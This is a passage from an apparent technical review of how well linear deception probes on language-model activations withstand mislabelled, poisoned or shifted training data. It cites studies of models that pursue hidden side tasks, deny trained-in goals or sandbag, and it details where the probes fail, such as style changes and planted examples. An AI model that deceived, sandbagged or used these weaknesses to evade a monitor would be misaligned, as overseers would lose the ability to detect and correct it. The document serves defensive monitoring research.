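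A single probe does worse across datasets than probes chosen for each dataset. Natarajan's team wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some aimed at one kind of deception such as bluffing or concealment, and used them to train probes on simple facts. Apollo's default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best single pair had 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each pair on the same data they used to score it. In a fairer check, the pair that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance.

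These probes were trained only on instructed facts, so a common plane may still exist despite their failures. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared difference-of-means directions in Llama-3.1-70B from prompts that told the model to deceive with those from scenarios that only gave it a reason to. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabricated statements and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

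A direction halfway between two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 has a cosine of 0.87 with each, so one probe could keep most of both signals. For k kinds of deception with equally strong signals and a cosine of c between every pair, the average direction keeps a fraction

√((1 + (k − 1)c)/k)

of each signal. With ten kinds, this is 74% at c = 0.5 and 32% at c = 0. One plane can therefore serve many related kinds of deception at the cost of a smaller margin, provided the training data includes them.

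Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Kumar trained logistic regressions on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using honest and dishonest system prompts to produce the two classes. On clean data, the AUROC was at least 0.998. A probe restricted to the leading principal component, the direction of greatest variance, reached 0.61 to 0.80, and Kumar rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction. With five components, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99, according to a summary on the website Papernotes (2026).

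But a linear probe on five components still scores activations along one direction of the full space, a weighted combination of the five. The result shows that the useful direction is not the one with the most variance, but a plane could still separate the two classes.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier in the transcript. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the user asks a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the label depends on whether the reply is true. The team trained four kinds of probe on nine models and tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent pursues a hidden side task alongside its official one.

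On most of the larger models, an average of six linear probes from different layers came within 0.05 AUROC of the other three kinds of probe, which have millions of parameters. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear average scored 0.89, a nonlinear probe that read the same token scored 0.94, and two probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98. A linear boundary at one token is therefore nearly sufficient for most of these models, but it clearly reduces performance on Kimi K3.

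A difference-of-means probe may fail to find a good separating plane even where one exists. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes activations that overlap considerably along the line between the class averages, although another linear classifier separates them fairly well.

### Perfect separation when dimensions outnumber examples

A probe with 8,193 weights can fit almost any labelling of the running example's 1,000 responses, whether or not the labels are correct. Even with 16,386 examples labelled by coin toss, it would have a 50% chance of fitting every label.

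The fit also has a margin. Suppose the 1,000 activations have length 1 and point in random directions, and the labels are random too. For a plane through the origin, the margin can't exceed the length of the average of y·x, which is about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. The best plane nearly reaches this limit, with a margin of about 0.03. Talwar's result for reversed labels requires a margin of some constant times 1/√d, and 1/√d is only 0.011 when d = 8,192. Random labels can therefore produce a margin almost three times 1/√d.

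The theorems refer to the margin of the clean distribution, which a developer can measure only on correctly labelled examples that the probe hasn't seen. If 300 such examples all lie on the correct side of the boundary by at least γ, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of clean examples violate the margin. This is why the near-perfect AUROCs on held-out data are evidence of separation.

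Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 152,980 examples, far more than the number of weights in any of their linear probes, so the probes were not guaranteed to separate the training data. The highest final training loss among their single-layer probes was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for constant guessing and nearly zero for a confident perfect fit. At least one layer in one model therefore seems not to have separated the classes well, although the same layer could have appeared to separate them perfectly on a small dataset.

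### Outliers and dominant directions

Talwar's rate for reversed labels and Shen's algorithm both assume that clean activations form clusters that are roughly isotropic (varying about equally in every direction) and log-concave, which rules out heavy tails. The strongest bound for the filter in robust averaging needs similar conditions.

The theorems' assumptions must hold for every weighted combination of activation entries. *Expected Attention* (2025), a paper on saving memory in language models, reports that activations mostly have a single peak and are approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. A few outliers can dominate an average, so the assumptions can fail even if most individual entries are approximately Gaussian.

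Some of these outliers are very large. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 text samples through 27 open models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. They count an entry as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models in their main comparison had at least one. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest entry was 696,320, while the median for the same token was 31. The Qwen3.5 models had much smaller peaks, between 122 and 956.

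Such a peak makes the margin theorems nearly useless if the developer scales all activations by the same factor so that the longest has length 1. An ordinary activation with 5,000 entries of size 31 has a length of about 2,200, or 0.3% of Gemma's peak. A margin of a tenth of an ordinary activation's length would shrink to about 0.0003 after scaling.

The location of the outliers limits the damage to a probe. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them in a few fixed entries, mostly at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. A probe that reads only the response avoids the first token but not the full stops. Suppose one entry is 1,000 at every full stop and near zero elsewhere. Its average over a 50-token response is about 20 if the response has one full stop and 60 if it has three. This variation from punctuation could hide the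 signal for deception. The outliers also persist through the middle layers, which deception probes often use.

The number of directions that carry most of the variance differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components. Their activations are closer to isotropic but still far from it, since perfectly isotropic activations with 4,096 dimensions would need 2,048 components to explain half of the variance.

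### What centring, whitening and projection change

Centring, which subtracts the overall average from every activation, improves Talwar's bound for reversed labels. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) treats an activation as the sum of a behaviour vector, noise and a bias shared by all activations, and centring removes the bias. Centring does not help a difference-of-means probe, because the shared bias already cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. It also leaves the spread and tails of the activations unchanged.

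Apollo's recipe also standardises the activations, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. Every entry then has a variance of 1, but combinations of entries may not. If each pair of the 8,192 entries had a correlation of 0.1, the variance along the direction that weights all entries equally would be about 820. Standardising doesn't remove heavy tails either. If an entry is zero in 999 of 1,000 activations and large in the other, that large value is still about 32 standard deviations from the entry's mean.

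One of the probes in *Telling FIBS* instead rescales each token's activation to the same length. A large activation in one token then can't shrink the other tokens' activations, which suits theorems that require a length of at most 1. But in a token with a massive activation, the outlying entry accounts for nearly all of that length.

Whitening goes further and makes the variance equal in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix, a whitening matrix W satisfies

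WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

In work on sentence embeddings, *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes whitening as largely eliminating the unequal variance. Whitening can't turn heavy tails into light ones, though, because an invertible linear transformation doesn't change whether data is log-concave.

Whitening also fails on small datasets. If a developer estimates Σ from the 1,000 training examples and whitens within the directions they span, all the examples end up equally far from each other. A filter then cannot detect planted points by their distance, and every division into two classes of 500 has the same margin. The developer could instead estimate Σ from a large amount of ordinary text, since this requires no labels, but it is unclear how well that matrix would describe the variation within deception scenarios.

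Projection onto fewer dimensions looks more promising. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations onto the 100 leading principal components of Apollo's role-play data. Probes trained and tested within each of three other deception datasets in this space reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the projection kept most of the relevant information. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 examples are also no longer automatically separable. However, an attacker can alter the projection by planting examples that share a direction, which adds variance along that direction and can push it into the leading 100 components.

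### Contamination and distribution shift

The error bound in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* applies only to new examples from the distribution that produced the clean training data. If deployment data follows a different distribution, the theorem gives no bound on the error there, even at η = 0.

A developer can treat a small shift between training and deployment data as contamination. Suppose a fraction t of deployment data is of a kind missing from the training data, and the rest matches. The training set is then like a sample of deployment data with a fraction t replaced. If t is 20% and another 5% of the data has wrong labels, total contamination η is 25%. The 2η bound on error is then 50%, which is no better than random guessing. The shift is much larger for a probe trained on instructed facts and used on software agents.

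Changing only the style of the text can make a probe fail. Kumar tested the Gemma 3 probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. Papernotes gives the mean AUROC as 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model, which had scored almost perfectly on clean data. Adding four of the styles to the training set raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983. The original training set covered too few styles, and no method for removing bad examples would have added the missing ones.

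Yoo and Skapars show that a probe trained on clean data can learn the wrong features. Their role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. They then used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 of the 100 principal components, but still fitted the weights only on role-play. The AUROC rose to 0.832. Choosing the same number of components by variance gave a far lower AUROC. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that worked for sandbagging, but the ordinary fit had put its weight on other directions. When a language model chose components from descriptions of their most extreme examples, without seeing any sandbagging data, the probe's AUROC was only 0.662.

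Transfer also depends on the training data. In Luikham's experiments, probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. When the probes also had to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed examples correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

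Broad training data can overcome much of this. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, another test of agents with hidden tasks, although most of their training transcripts were artificial and came from other models. Performance was still improving at 153,000 examples. They also made the test resemble the training data. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". This removes whatever the surrounding text adds to both scores.

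The same approach worked on most of the fine-tuned models with hidden goals where Cooney and colleagues' probes had performed near chance. On five of eight such models, including one new one, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. The models' own probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to the follow-up did about as well as the probe, with medians of 0.913 and 0.908 respectively. These results are encouraging about distribution shift, but contamination theory does not predict them, and a developer would have to test each new kind of deployment.

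### A clean reference sample

The polynomial filter in *The Power of Iterative Filtering*, Blanc's method and its faster successor all need unlabelled examples known to come from the clean distribution. Ordinary chat can partly serve as this clean sample for honest behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 Alpaca exchanges to set the threshold of their rebuilt Apollo probe. But a filter needs a reference sample that resembles the honest half of the training set, such as truthful reports from a model with a reason to lie. A truthful report about insider trading could look like an outlier next to recipes and homework help, and the filter might remove it.

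Deceptive behaviour is harder to sample. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, collecting 500 deceptive examples requires about 500,000 replies and a reliable way to identify the deceptive ones. The developer could avoid the search by using raw traffic as the reference sample, but the clean training data would then have to follow the same distribution, with about one deceptive example in 1,000. At that rate, a bound on average error would not ensure that the probe detects deception.

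Researchers therefore produce deception artificially. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that "models rarely spontaneously deceive" and used games, instructions, pressure and disreputable personas to elicit deception. Luikham gave the model incentives to deceive but obtained few fabrications, and abandoned a plan to study distortion because examples were too hard to produce. The percentages in a follow-up test on fabrications could have come from as few as 29 responses.

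A generated reference sample can also inherit the faults of the training set, such as truthful answers from a model that was told to lie. A clean sample of only honest behaviour would help expose junk planted among the honest examples, but would not reveal that an insider had deleted all the examples of sandbagging.

### An upper limit on η and a rule to recover

Many robust estimators take the contamination rate as an input, although most of the ones Anderson and Phillips tested were not sensitive to it. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method that removes the need for this input with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer can do something similar by running the estimator at several assumed rates. At each rate, the theorem gives a ball around the estimate that contains the true average if the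 assumed rate is high enough. The developer then picks the lowest rate whose ball overlaps the balls for all higher rates, which keeps the error to at most three times the bound for the true rate.

This yields a good estimate, but the developer can't tell how good, because the bound still depends on the unknown η. To state a guarantee, the developer needs an upper limit on η from another source. Audits of different datasets suggest very different limits. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%, whereas rechecking changed about a quarter of the labels in the Hopkins data. The 0.74% estimate treats Claude Fable 5's verdicts as correct, so its interval doesn't account for mistakes that Fable shares with the models that filtered the labels. Audits also don't cover examples that an attacker adds afterwards.

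*Telling FIBS* has a low error rate largely because it defines its target narrowly, as statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues considered this target the most promising. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: clear evidence in the conversation, the model's answer once they remove an incentive to lie, or training that the model could not have learned from without absorbing the fact. Nearly all the training data relies on clear evidence in the conversation or on well-known facts, so a reader can check the labels without studying the model.

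Most of the theorems assume that some rule assigns every clean activation a definite label. A probe can recover that rule very accurately and still not detect deception. According to Papernotes, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" in one of Kumar's datasets may not involve true deception, because models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The probes' near-perfect AUROC on this data suggests that they learned to detect the instruction to lie.

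The right label may also depend on the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. Their probe detected false denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but flagged only 2% of the denials to free-tier users. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for a model trained to underperform at mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, and other tests support the one about mathematics. But if a probe's failure can count as evidence that the label was wrong, its error rate depends on which failures are blamed on the labels.

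The heavy-contamination theorem in *The Power of Iterative Filtering* does not require any classifier in the family to reproduce the clean labels exactly. Its error bound includes the best classifier's errors on those labels, so if 200 of the 1,000 responses had no settled label, they could raise the bound by up to 20 percentage points.

### How much the mismatch matters

The geometric assumptions are sufficient conditions, so a method may work on data that violates them. For example, log-concave data satisfies Talwar's dense pancakes condition, but other data can too. Shifting the data preserves the condition, and mixing several suitable distributions preserves it approximately.

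Weaker guarantees require fewer assumptions. Random label errors don't change the direction of the difference of means, however the activations are distributed, and this result requires neither a margin nor a reference sample. The filter's basic guarantee requires only bounded variance. The steering vectors in Anderson and colleagues' experiments also tolerated moderate corruption, although the data did not meet the theorems' conditions.

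This defence is much weaker against an attacker, who can look for cases where the assumptions fail, such as a rare kind of deception with few neighbours.

It also does not apply to distribution shift or missing labels. The margin and tail conditions help prove that a probe will be accurate, but the deployment distribution and the labelling rule determine what accuracy means. A better proof could do without log-concavity, but it could not guarantee performance on a kind of deception that the training data gives no information about. For accidental errors in a broad dataset, the odd shape of the activation distribution is therefore probably a smaller concern than the choice of scenarios and labels.

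| Assumption | Results that need it | Evidence from deception data and activations |
|---|---|---|
| One plane separates the classes with a margin | Hinge-loss guarantees of Talwar and Shen | Nearly true within many datasets; probes trained on instructed facts transfer poorly; a margin on 1,000 training examples shows little |
| Activations are nearly isotropic, with light tails | The filter's strongest bound; Talwar's rate for reversed labels; Shen's algorithm | False for raw activations in most open models measured; whitening evens out the variance but leaves heavy tails |
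| Clean training data matches deployment | All bounds on classification error | Often false; varied styles and scenarios in training help considerably |
| A clean reference sample exists | Polynomial filtering; reducing the error from 3η/2 to η | Available for ordinary honest chat, scarce for deception |
| The developer knows an upper limit on η | Many robust mean estimators; any numerical guarantee | Estimates range from under 1% to about 25%; no audit limits later tampering |
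| A true labelling rule exists | Bounded-contamination and margin guarantees | Clear when a reply contradicts the transcript; disputed for role-play and personas |

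## Checks and certificates computed on the dataset itself

A developer who doubts that activations meet the theorems' assumptions can compute some guarantees from the training set itself. A robustness certificate is a number of training examples that can change while one particular verdict of a classifier provably stays the same. Certificates hold for any activations, however heavy their tails, but they usually cover changes to only 1% or 2% of the training set. The developer can also measure the probe's errors directly on a small trusted set.

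### Partition-and-vote training

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify a classifier by splitting its training data:

1. Assign every example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Run all k classifiers on each new response and take the majority verdict.

If the rule in step 1 ignores labels, reversing one label affects one part and can switch at most one vote. Suppose a team divides the 1,000 examples into 50 parts, and 40 of the 50 probes flag a response as deceptive. An adversary has to switch 15 votes even to produce a tie, so reversing fewer than 15 labels (1.5% of the data) cannot overturn the verdict.

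Replacing a whole example can switch two votes instead of one, because removing the original affects one part and its replacement may land in another. The certificate for the same 40–10 verdict then covers only seven replacements.

The guarantee works in both directions, so it also applies to a dataset that is already contaminated. If at most 14 of the recorded labels are wrong, probes trained on the correct labels would have given the same verdict, though that verdict may still be wrong.

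The drawback is that each probe trains on only 20 examples. In the earlier idealised example with class averages 5 apart, a difference-of-means probe trained on 20 responses classifies about 62% of new ones correctly. A typical vote would be 31 to 19, which five reversed labels could not overturn, and only about one response in 50 would get 40 correct votes. The majority would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 95% for a single probe trained on all 1,000 examples.

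More parts allow larger certificates but leave less data in each part. Even a unanimous vote among 50 probes withstands only 24 reversals. Withstanding 50 reversals (η = 5%) takes at least 101 parts of about ten examples each, and withstanding 250 takes at least 501 parts of about two. This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the number of bad examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If so, partition-and-vote training is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

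Good features reduce the accuracy lost by training each classifier on a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, into 1,000 parts. Classifiers that learned everything from their own part were 23% accurate on average. When they shared features learned from all the unlabelled images, they averaged 76%, and their majority vote was 89% accurate. Deception probes are closer to the case with shared features, because the language model's activations don't depend on the probe's labels.

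Levine and Feizi reduced each part to a single label in a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then used each of the 13,007 labels as one vote on which cluster was which. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and reversing any 5,952 labels (46%) would not have changed that. This works only if the natural clusters match the classes, and deception data might instead split into fiction and non-fiction.

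If labelling errors are clustered, the data needs to be divided differently. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, train each voting classifier on data from a limited period, so an attacker who is active only briefly can affect only a few votes, however many examples they plant. A developer could instead train one probe per scenario. If ten such probes would all flag a response when trained on correct labels, mislabelling four entire scenarios could not change the majority vote, even though that might be 40% of the data. But probes trained on one kind of deception often transfer poorly to others, so unanimous votes would probably be rare.

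### Smoothing and exact certificates

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, keep the dataset whole and add noise to its labels. Imagine reversing each training label with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this many times. The smoothed verdict is the one that wins most often. If it wins in a share p of the runs, it withstands r reversed labels whenever

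r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q)).

Training so many classifiers would be slow, so the researchers use least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. Its score for a new response is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ αᵢyᵢ, where the coefficients αᵢ depend on the activations but not on the labels. This lets them calculate a lower bound on p without sampling.

A higher q makes it easier to certify a verdict but leaves less information in the labels. For a verdict to withstand 50 reversals at q = 40%, all but about 1 in 13,000 runs must produce it, and 1,000 labels with that much noise contain only as much information as about 40 correct ones. At q = 10% the labels are far more informative, but only about 1 in 10⁷⁷ runs may produce a different verdict.

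One experiment, similar to the running example, used a training set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, with features from a network already trained on other images. Without the defence, a simple attack could change more than 99% of the test verdicts by reversing at most 23 labels (1.3%), chosen separately for each test image. The smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of the test images against any 23 reversals, and on at least half of them with up to about 5% of the labels reversed. The method assumes fewer features than training examples, so a developer with 1,000 responses would first have to compress the activations without using the labels.

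For some linear classifiers, a developer can calculate the exact number of label reversals needed to change a prediction. When the score is Σ αᵢyᵢ, reversing a label shifts it by a known amount, so the worst attack reverses the most influential labels first. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) and *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) use this property of least squares to calculate the number exactly.

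*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to hinge-loss classifiers with strong regularisation. If the regularisation is strong enough, every training example has the same weight whatever its label, and the fit reduces to Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the difference-of-means direction when the classes are balanced. To certify a verdict on a new activation t, the developer computes yᵢ(xᵢ·t) for every training example and counts how many of the largest contributions must change sign before the total does.

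In the idealised example, a typical verdict from this single probe withstands about 13 reversed labels, compared with five for the vote among 50 probes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found, on real images, that a single model trained on all the data had considerably higher certified accuracy than a vote among models trained on parts of it.

They also improved the certificate for votes. Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that one reversed label is enough to switch a probe's vote, but it often takes more. If each of the 40 probes in the majority needed three reversals to switch, the 40–10 verdict would withstand 44 reversals instead of 14.

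| Method | Training examples | Test images provably classified correctly | Changes withstood | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 60,000 digits | Half | 645 reversed labels | 1.1% |
| Levine and Feizi | 50,000 photographs | Half | 392 reversed labels | 0.8% |
| Levine and Feizi | 50,000 photographs | Half | 9 insertions or deletions | 0.02% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 1,800 photographs | 81.3% | 23 reversed labels | 1.3% |
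| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | 50,000 photographs | Some | 1,000 reversed labels | 2% |

These certificates let the adversary choose a different set of labels to reverse for each test example. A real attacker has to choose one set for all future responses, so the actual damage may be smaller. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) certifies a whole test set against one shared set of reversals, and also handles hinge-loss classifiers with weaker regularisation. But according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the calculation is practical only for a few hundred training examples. Ordinary logistic regression has no such simple exact formula, because reversing one label also changes how strongly the other examples influence the fit.

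### Testing whether data fits a noise model

A developer could try to test a noise model instead of assuming it. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that either rejects a dataset or returns a plane with a certificate. Whatever the data, the certificate guarantees that no other plane through the origin fits the recorded labels better by more than ε.

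The algorithm is guaranteed to accept with high probability only under stricter conditions. The activations must be Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the true boundary must pass through the origin, and the labels must have Massart noise, with each label's probability of being flipped capped clearly below one half.

The same activation almost never occurs twice, so nobody can measure the flip rate at each activation directly. The algorithm instead finds a candidate plane and checks it against all other planes at once. Two planes disagree only on the examples in the wedges between them. On Gaussian data, planes at an angle of 18° disagree on 10% of examples. If the candidate contradicts 25% of the recorded labels, and these are spread evenly across the dataset, it contradicts a quarter of the labels in the wedges, or 2.5% of the dataset. The other plane contradicts the remaining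 7.5%, so its error on the recorded labels is 5 percentage points higher.

The algorithm can't check every rival plane individually, so it cuts the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate plane. In each strip, it compares averages of products of activation entries with the values that Gaussian data would give. Under Massart noise, the mislabelled examples need not be spread evenly, so the algorithm uses a version of this test that still passes when some of the Gaussian examples are missing.

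With 8,192 entries, products of up to four entries require about 190 trillion averages per strip. The test's requirements also rise steeply as the flip rate approaches one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to planes with any threshold. The number of examples this version needs grows roughly as d raised to the power 1/(1 − 2η)², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At d = 8,192, this is about 68,000 for a cap of 5% and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for a cap of 25%. The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid this kind of growth.

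Raw activations would probably fail the test because they are not Gaussian, and we could not tell whether the labels or the activations caused the failure. Passing the test would not show that the labels are correct either. In the earlier example, where a script labelled all fiction as deceptive, a plane separates the script's two classes perfectly, so the labels look free of noise even though a quarter of them are wrong.

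### What a trusted set can support

Checking labels by hand gives evidence about both the dataset and the probe. If a developer audits 100 randomly chosen labels and finds 25 wrong, the 95% interval for η is about 17% to 35%. If only 5 are wrong, the interval is 2% to 11%. At a 25% error rate, the developer would need to audit about 290 labels in total to narrow the interval to 5 percentage points either side.

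An audit can also test whether a certificate applies. For the 40–10 verdict, the developer needs to know that at most 14 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Checking about 180 randomly chosen labels and finding no errors would support this at 95% confidence. With 5% contamination, the developer should expect about nine errors in a sample of that size.

A trusted set is even more useful for testing the finished probe. If the true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms on n honest responses would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 checked honest responses with no false alarms support a false positive rate below 1% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, catching all of 29 checked deceptive responses supports a catch rate above 90%, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. If the probe makes one mistake on each kind of response, the required numbers rise to 473 honest responses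 and 46 deceptive ones.

The developer has to choose the probe and its threshold before this test. If the developer tried 20 probes, each with a false positive rate of exactly 1% and with independent errors, the chance that at least one passed the 299-example test would be 64%.

These results apply only to the kind of data sampled. If the 29 deceptive responses include no sandbagging, the results provide no evidence about sandbagging. To support a 90% catch rate in each of ten scenarios separately, a developer would need 29 deceptive responses per scenario, or 290 in total, before any correction for running ten tests.

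The probe's errors on responses to the same prompt may also be correlated. In the worst case, 299 honest responses to ten prompts provide only as much information as ten independent responses. Ten responses without a false alarm can rule out only false positive rates above 26%.

A larger audit does not help if the auditors share the labellers' mistake. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but 200 of those errors come from a mistaken rule that the auditors also apply. Auditors who checked 100 labels would find about five errors and estimate that η is between 2% and 11%, when it is actually 25%. This could realistically happen because people disagree about what counts as deception. A probe that had learned the mistaken rule could also pass the tests of its false positive and catch rates.

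### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

If a developer knows how often each class is mislabelled, a corrected loss can remove the resulting bias. Nagarajan Natarajan and three colleagues published the method in 2013 in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. As before, p₊ and p₋ are the flip rates for deceptive and honest responses. Let L_D and L_H be the losses that the probe would incur on a response if its label were "deceptive" or "honest". For an example labelled "deceptive", the corrected loss is

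((1 − p₋)L_D − p₊L_H) / (1 − p₊ − p₋),

and for one labelled "honest" it is

((1 − p₊)L_H − p₋L_D) / (1 − p₊ − p₋).

A truly deceptive response gets the first loss with probability 1 − p₊ and the second with probability p₊. The L_H terms cancel in the average, leaving L_D. For an honest response, the L_D terms cancel in the same way, leaving L_H. The average training loss is therefore the same as if every label were correct.

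An audit samples responses by label rather than by true class, so it does not measure p₊ and p₋ directly. Suppose 34% of 500 "deceptive" labels and 13% of 500 "honest" labels are wrong, as the disputed Liars' Bench labels would imply if the checker were always right. The dataset then contains 605 honest responses, of which 170 have the wrong label, so p₋ is 28%. It contains 395 deceptive responses, of which 65 have the wrong label, so p₊ is 16%.

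The correction can backfire on small datasets. At a flip rate of 25% in both classes, the corrected logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) − z/2, where z is positive when the probe agrees with the recorded label. This loss falls without limit as z grows, so the probe fits the wrong labels with ever greater confidence unless the developer regularises strongly or compresses the activations.

The correction also assumes that errors fall at random within each class. In the fiction example, the script mislabels half of the honest responses and none of the deceptive ones, so p₋ is 50% and p₊ is zero. But all the errors are in honest fiction. Applying the correction to a loss that is linear in the score leaves the direction unchanged, 63° from the true one. The developer could estimate separate flip rates for fiction and non-fiction, but only after discovering that the errors depend on whether a response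 is fiction. Even then, the script labels all fiction as deceptive, so its labels contain no information about which stories are honest.

### Removing examples that resemble verified errors

A trusted set can also help to find more bad examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with a few verified examples, some clean and some poisoned, and compare every other training example with them. For a candidate i, let sim(i, j) be the cosine similarity between its features and those of verified example j. Let gⱼ be 1 if example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that the candidate is poisoned is

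ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j)).

The method removes the candidate if this value is at least one half. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar examples. The method learns τ and the feature extractor from a separate set of images, so it fits no parameters to the verified set.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE used 22 verified images: two clean images from each of the ten categories and two poisoned images. The attackers had subtly altered 500 training images without changing their labels, so that the trained model would misclassify a chosen target image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average while removing less than 2% of the training set, although 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On a harder dataset, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

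The method would need changes to work on deception labels. Its similarity score ignores labels, so it can't distinguish a correctly labelled honest story from an identical one labelled "deceptive". A developer could instead compare each example only with verified examples that have the same label.

Raw activations may also be too similar to one another. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, τ was about 13. With that value, if all cosine similarities lay between 0.95 and 0.99 and two of 22 examples were poisoned, a candidate's estimated probability could not exceed about 14%, and the method would remove nothing. Subtracting the overall mean activation first would probably help.

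Clustered errors can make this kind of cleaning easier, because one verified error may expose many similar ones. But the verified set has to include an example from that cluster. A random sample of 22 examples has a 10% chance of missing a scenario that makes up a tenth of the data, and a 64% chance of missing one that makes up 2%. The verified set also needs to cover the clean examples well. When Han and colleagues chose the clean images at random instead of balancing them across categories, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

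Mistakes by the people who verify the examples would carry over to the rest of the dataset. Han and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a study of five other defences that rely on a clean reference set. The defences' performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One mistake in a verified set of 22 examples is 4.5% of the set.
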